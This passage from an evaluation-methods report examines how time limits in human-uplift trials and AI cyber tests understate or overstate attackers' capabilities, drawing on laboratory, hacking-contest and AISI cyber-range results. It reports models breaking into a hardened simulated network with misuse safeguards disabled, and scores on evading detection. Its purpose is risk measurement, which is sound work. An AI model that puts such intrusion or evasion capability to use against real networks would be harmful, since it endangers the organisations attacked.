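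The 13-hour exercise was the exception, with no significant difference between the control arm (58%) and the AI arm (53%). Its length probably wasn't the reason. Everyone received the key research paper at the start, so nobody had to search for it, and only about 15 people took part. Both arms also scored zero on one of the programming tasks, which is another floor effect.

Time limits also affect the comparison with experts. Novices with AI outscored experts without it on three of the four problem sets with expert results. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes on the shortest sets. With equal time, the experts might have outscored the novices.

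*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares this study with the laboratory trial and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. That is plausible, but the studies also measured different things. This study scored separate answers, whereas the laboratory trial's main result required people to complete several difficult tasks within eight weeks. On the trial's cell-growing task, where success wasn't too rare to reveal a difference, the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high with AI. On this fairer comparison, AI still helps more with digital work, but by less than the main results suggest.

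The review also suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. RAND's hacking results suggest the opposite. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that prior biology experience changed the benefit on the cell task, but few of their participants had much experience.

### Measures that lose less to a time limit

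When a deadline stops people from finishing a task, counting the steps they completed still shows much of the effect of AI help. In the five-stage example, people complete an average of one stage in eight hours without AI and two with it. About 25 people in each arm would be enough to detect this difference, compared with roughly 190 for the difference in complete successes. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees also recommended measuring sub-tasks for this reason.

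Steps have to be defined carefully because a loose definition can move the apparent point of failure from choosing materials to using them, as the reanalysis of the laboratory trial shows. Steps also aren't independent evidence, since anyone who reaches the fifth has passed the first four. The AI arm's lead at 21 of 22 steps in the laboratory trial is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds. In Hong and colleagues' own model, the probability that AI helped people progress is between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

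An easier criterion for success can also help. In a 72-hour hacking contest covered by Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, about 73% of teams with AI agents finished at least one of the 36 challenges, compared with 46% of teams without them. Both rates are well above zero. But teams chose whether to use AI, so the 27-point gap may partly reflect other differences between the two groups. Finishing one challenge may also be only weakly related to finishing a full attack.

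Researchers can also compare how long people take to reach each step. Survival analysis lets them include the people who never reach it.

Hong and colleagues averaged how long people went without success, up to a cut-off, and counted the full period for anyone who never succeeded. For growing cells, the average was 33.3 days with AI and 39.3 without, a difference of 6.0 days (95% interval 1.0 to 11.1). This difference was clearer than the one in final success rates because the average reflects both whether and when people succeeded.

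In the constructed example, survival analysis would estimate that AI doubles the completion rate, whatever the length of the trial. Longer trials only make the estimate more precise, because more people finish. Detecting a doubling takes about 71 successes across both arms. A trial with 75 people in each arm could be expected to have about 6 successes after one hour, 38 after eight hours and 94 after 28.

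The core sequence in the laboratory trial produced only nine successes. Survival analysis couldn't make up for so few successes, and the average time without success was about 52 of 53 days in both arms.

| Measure | What it adds | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Success by the deadline | Counts only the result that matters most | Floor and ceiling effects |
| Steps completed | Credit for partial progress | Early steps may be easy or badly defined |
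| Average time of finishers | Easy to understand | Leaves out slow and failed attempts |
| Survival analysis | Uses times and unfinished attempts together | Needs enough successes |
| Regular best guesses | Shows the gap at many points in time | Interruptions, and people pace themselves |

Scores after two hours of a 13-hour exercise can't substitute for scores from a two-hour trial, because someone with 13 hours may sensibly spend the first two reading.

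These measures are useful only if they capture the ability that matters. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that AI can improve speed or scores without improving the skill a study claims to test. It also recommends a statistical significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims, instead of the usual 0.05. The results for growing cells would not meet that threshold, but the overall result from Zhang and colleagues would.

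### How long a trial should last

Longer trials take more of participants' time. The laboratory trial used about 22,600 hours in total, compared with at most 1,256 for RAND's hacking trial. Long trials also lose participants. In the laboratory trial, 25 of the 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as failures unless they had already succeeded.

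The AI can change during the trial as well. Participants in the laboratory trial gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. Someone who finished in July had different help from someone who finished in late August. Paskov and colleagues point out that such a trial measures the effect of access to a changing set of tools. Keeping the control arm from using AI also becomes harder when a trial lasts for weeks.

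Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. A two-week trial that relied on participants' opinions would have made the AI look more helpful.

The exponential example suggests a rough rule for choosing a trial's length. If AI makes people up to four times as fast, the gap between the arms peaks when between 37% and 63% of the control arm has finished. Researchers could run a pilot study to find out how long that takes, but it would need to be fairly large because people are bad at guessing completion rates. For the laboratory trial, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the control arm would complete the core sequence, almost twice the share that did.

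Another option is to set the number of successes in advance instead of the end date, as some medical trials do. The trial would then continue until, say, 71 people had finished the task. This protects against having too few successes if the task is unexpectedly hard, but several new generations of the AI might be released before the trial ends.

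## What tests lasting hours can say about attackers who have months

Even an eight-week trial is short compared with some real attacks.

| Test or project | Length | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's hacking trial | 8 hours | One working session |
| University penetration test | 10 hours, within four days | Work and automated scans |
| Most professional penetration tests | 1–2 weeks | Paid work to an agreed deadline |
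| Median intrusion investigated by Mandiant in 2024 | 11 days | From entry to detection |
| Laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues | 8 weeks | At most 156 hours of work |
| SolarWinds operation | About 15 months | From first known access to discovery |
| Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programme | About 5 years | Several projects, with many setbacks |

Professional penetration tests imitate real attacks only as closely as commercial costs allow, according to *Commercial offensive cyber capabilities* (2025), a study for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The researchers had only three months. They approached 294 organisations and interviewed 18, none of them hackers for hire, so they learned more about penetration testers than about real attackers.

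The 11 days come from Mandiant, a Google-owned security company that investigates break-ins. The figure excludes preparation before entry and intrusions that nobody has discovered. In the SolarWinds case, hackers working for Russian intelligence had access to an American software company by September 2019. They hid malicious code in an update that reached customers from March 2020, and a security firm exposed the operation that December. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group with its own companies and trained scientists, pursued biological and chemical weapons from about 1990 until police raided it in 1995.

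These durations include both work and waiting. Four people working full-time for six months put in about 4,000 hours, or 500 times as long as each of RAND's participants had. But one person who spends four hours a week on an attack works only about 100 hours in the same six months. A study could match that attacker's working time by paying someone for 100 hours over three weeks, but it would not reproduce the opportunities that come with six calendar months.

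### What months give an attacker

Learning depends mostly on hours worked, so a longer test can reproduce it. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimate how AI changes the risk from nine kinds of attack. They point out that once attackers have found a way to move between machines on a network, the same method may well work again. In an eight-hour session, someone who takes six hours to find that method has only two left to use it.

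Repeated attempts also take working hours. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker who tries 50 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. But a 2% success rate in a test could also mean that one participant in 50 has the necessary skill and the other 49 would fail however often they tried. Researchers can find out which is true by letting the same people try again, but an eight-hour test of a long attack leaves no time for that.

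Reconnaissance takes both work and calendar time. Over several weeks, an attacker can learn about a company's staff, suppliers and routines. A simulated network usually has no real staff to observe, so a longer session on it would add little.

Waiting takes calendar time but almost no work. The code in the SolarWinds update stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation, so a ten-hour test of it could have recorded no activity. Attackers can also wait for the target to become vulnerable. Suppose a usable flaw appears in a company's software once a month and the company takes seven days to fix it. An attacker with a single eight-hour session at a random time has about a 24% chance of finding an unfixed flaw, while one who can wait a month is certain to find one. If the company fixes flaws within 12 hours, the patient attacker still gets an opening but has to use it quickly, which a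 fast AI system would make easier.

A longer test could reproduce some of this if the researchers added new software, flaws and staff accounts to the network during the test. But they would have to decide how often openings appear, and that choice could largely determine the result.

Attackers with months also have time to recruit help. Some criminals specialise in selling stolen login details, so an attacker can buy access instead of finding a way in. Researchers could let trial participants recruit one another, but couldn't give them access to a criminal market.

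For attackers who use AI, the main benefit of having more time may be access to the next model. On AISI's 32-step range, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens. If a tenfold larger budget gave this model the full 59% gain mentioned earlier, and each further tenfold increase added the same number of steps, it would need about 70 billion tokens to average all 32. Anthropic's next leading model completed the range two months later, so an attacker would have gained more by waiting for it than by continuing with Opus 4.6.

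### When persistence stops paying

Short tests understate danger when failure has no consequences for the attacker, because real attackers can keep trying while test participants have to stop after a day. On a defended network, though, each attempt may alert somebody.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and leads to a discovery that ends the campaign with probability q. The chance of success within n attempts is

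P = p/(p + q) × (1 − (1 − p − q)^n)

The first part is the chance that a finished campaign ended in success instead of discovery. The second is the chance that the campaign has finished by the nth attempt. This table uses a 2% chance of success per attempt.

| Attempts | Nobody is watching | 5% chance of discovery each time | 20% chance of discovery each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
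| 10 | 18% | 15% | 8% |
| 50 | 64% | 28% | 9% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 29% | 9% |

A test that allows only one attempt gives the same 2% in every column, so it can't show how much persistence would add. If the chance of discovery is 20%, an attacker with unlimited time does hardly better than one with ten attempts. But discovery doesn't always end a campaign. Criminals who want money can move on to another company, while spies who want a particular secret may have to start over against a target that now expects them.

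Other setbacks build up over months too. People quit, money runs out, and the target may replace software the attacker has spent weeks studying. Multiplying an eight-hour result by the number of working days in six months would therefore badly overstate the danger.

AI could weaken the defenders' advantage by shortening attacks. If defenders have a 10% chance of noticing an intruder on any given day, about 35% of ten-day attacks would go unnoticed, compared with 94% of 15-hour attacks. But this assumes that a fast attack attracts no more attention per day than a slow one. An AI system that sets off as many alarms in 15 hours as a person does in ten days would be just as likely to be noticed. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, predicts that AI will make hostile groups faster and more efficient and let them operate on a larger scale, while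 leaving their goals much the same.

### AISI's hardest cyber range

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, typically needed about fifteen hours to break into the most secure network AISI had built. The network simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), its corporate, management and research systems are separate, and the NCSC helped to review its security design. The models had to obtain an administrator's credential for the research systems. Unlike on earlier networks, AISI had not deliberately planted a route to it.

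| Result | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 completed | None |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | – |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 | – |

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* and other coverage compared the fastest run, 5 hours 18 minutes, with the five months AISI spent building the network. But building a network and attacking it are different jobs, and the median run took almost three times as long as the fastest. TecnoAndroid's *GPT 6.2 Astra buca una rete protetta in 5 ore* reports that the longest run lasted nearly 59 hours and that the experts had not identified a complete route. No human attack time exists for comparison, so the result can't contribute to a time horizon.

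Time limits affect these models' results, as they do people's. GPT-6.2 Astra would have failed at least half of its runs with an eight-hour limit, and GPT-6 Astra at least half with a 24-hour limit. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run when it could keep going, so a one-day test would have made it look much less dangerous than it was.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". This is a fair description of what the models can do on this network, since larger budgets, better supporting software or a human partner might have improved their results. AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

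As an estimate of the danger to a real company, however, the same result could be too high:

- AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse.
- The network ran automated protection software, but no security team watched for intruders or responded to them.
- AISI had turned off some Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation.
- A router error let the models reach internal services without first breaking into a computer on the edge of the network.

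Because of the router error, the models started inside the network, which AISI calls "assumed compromise", although they still had no login credentials. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI will test future models from both inside and outside the network. Real attackers can also start inside by buying access, but the 15.4 hours don't include the time or money spent getting in, and the test stopped before any theft or damage.

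The lack of active defenders matters most for attackers who take months, because they have to stay hidden. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found little progress in evading detection. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though it succeeded at 100% of simulated network attacks, up from the older model's 94%. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. One pair of evasion scores is weak evidence, but it suggests that these models are improving faster at quick attacks than at slow, stealthy ones.

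Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, as saying that the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Haigh also thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees.

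### How much warning short tests give

A short test that understates the danger can still be useful if its results rise before the danger does. AISI's tests on short hacking tasks gave fairly good early warning. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. In April, a model completed the 32-step range for the first time. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, also drew on AISI's figures in a warning, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, though greater awareness may explain some of the increase.

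The trend didn't show when a model would overcome a particular barrier. Engadget reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve its hardest range, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first attempt.

Short tests also produce results soon enough to be useful. The report on the eight-week laboratory trial appeared at least four months after the trial ended. Haigh estimates that models anyone can download are four to six months behind the leading ones at hacking. The results of a hacking trial on the same schedule might therefore appear just as a model as capable as the one tested became free to download. A test that takes a day or two can inform the decision whether to release a model.

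This advantage disappears if a short test produces a floor effect, as RAND's trial did on its harder attacks. Anyone who tracked only the rate of complete successes on those attacks would have had no warning of what AI agents could do a few months later.

### What guidance asks developers to report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* requires developers who include a human comparison group to state how much time people had and what resources they could use. To get full credit, they must also explain how they motivated participants and report how long people actually spent on a typical question. For the AI system, they must state limits such as the maximum number of tokens to get full credit.

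The standard advises test designers to imitate likely attackers' conditions in many cases, where possible. But it grades how clearly a developer reports a test, not whether the test was long enough. Its example of a good report describes experts who had up to eight hours, a limit based on a pilot with three other experts. A developer could copy this approach and get full credit without discussing how long an attacker would have.

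STREAM also warns of the opposite error, in which people with too little time or motivation set a low standard and make a model look more dangerous than it is. Short tests comparing people with AI therefore don't always understate the danger.

STREAM's forecasting rules come closest to dealing with attackers who have months. Under these rules, developers should say how a model's performance might improve over the next three to six months as people find better ways to use it, or over the next 12 to 24 months if anyone can download the model.

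The European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) asks developers to get as much out of a model in testing as the relevant attackers could, and to provide enough computing power for long and repeated runs. In the NCSC's advice to organisations that might be attacked, Haigh tells them to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably obsolete, and to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days.

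### Longer trials, separate stages and expert forecasts

Longer trials are the most direct remedy, but they are expensive. A team of five working full-time for three months puts in about 2,500 hours, which costs $188,000 at $75 an hour. With 30 teams in each arm, the trial would cost more than $11 million. Paying individuals for four hours a week over six months would cost only about $7,800 each. This schedule would give them time to think between sessions and allow the simulated network to change during the trial, but it would not provide enough working hours for a large project.

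Both designs assume that volunteers stay as determined as real attackers and that those who drop out resemble those who continue. Murray and colleagues point out that nobody can run a realistic study of the most capable states attacking espionage targets.

Splitting an attack into stages is cheaper, because researchers can test each stage separately and have every participant start it afresh. Murray and colleagues make a similar split on paper, using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' methods under 14 aims. They assume that every stage they include has to succeed, so they multiply the stages' chances of success to get the chance of a complete attack.

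Persistence can greatly increase the chance that a multi-stage attack succeeds. If an attack has five stages and people succeed at each stage half the time, only 3% of attacks succeed. With three independent tries at each stage, the chance of passing a stage rises to 88% and the chance of completing the attack rises to 51%. A test that allows one try per stage could measure every stage correctly and still underestimate a persistent attacker's chance of success by a factor of 16.

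The method also treats the stages of an attack as separate, although they affect one another. An attacker who does the early stages well learns things that help in the later ones, and a careless attacker may already have alerted the defenders by then. Murray and colleagues leave out how defenders might respond to AI-assisted attacks because they think attackers will probably adopt AI before defenders do. This assumption is more plausible for an attack lasting a day than for one lasting a year.

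The third remedy is to ask experts how results from short tests would change over months. Murray and colleagues asked nine security specialists to estimate, for one type of attack, how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage it does. Extra time matters most for the number of attempts and the chance of success. The specialists' estimates varied much more for quantities such as the number of attempts than for probabilities. For the other eight types of attack, Murray and colleagues used AI models to simulate experts, and they advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

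Expert forecasts assume that specialists know how performance grows with time. That assumption is hard to check because attackers rarely publish their failures. Even estimates for a fixed task can differ. In one report, AISI estimated that its 32-step range takes 14 hours of expert work, while Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* gives around 20 hours.

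| Remedy | What it assumes | What it handles best |
|---|---|---|
| Longer trials | Volunteers persist as real attackers would | Learning and repeated attempts |
| Separate stages | Results for the stages can simply be multiplied | Finding the step that stops people |
| Expert forecasts | Specialists can judge months from hours | Waiting, recruiting and defenders' reactions |

A single long trial could test the two cheaper methods. Researchers would make two forecasts of how many teams would complete the whole attack in three months, one based on people's results on separate stages and the other on expert predictions. They would then run the trial to see which forecast was closer. If either was accurate, they could rely on that method for the next few models, whose developers are unlikely to wait three months for a result.
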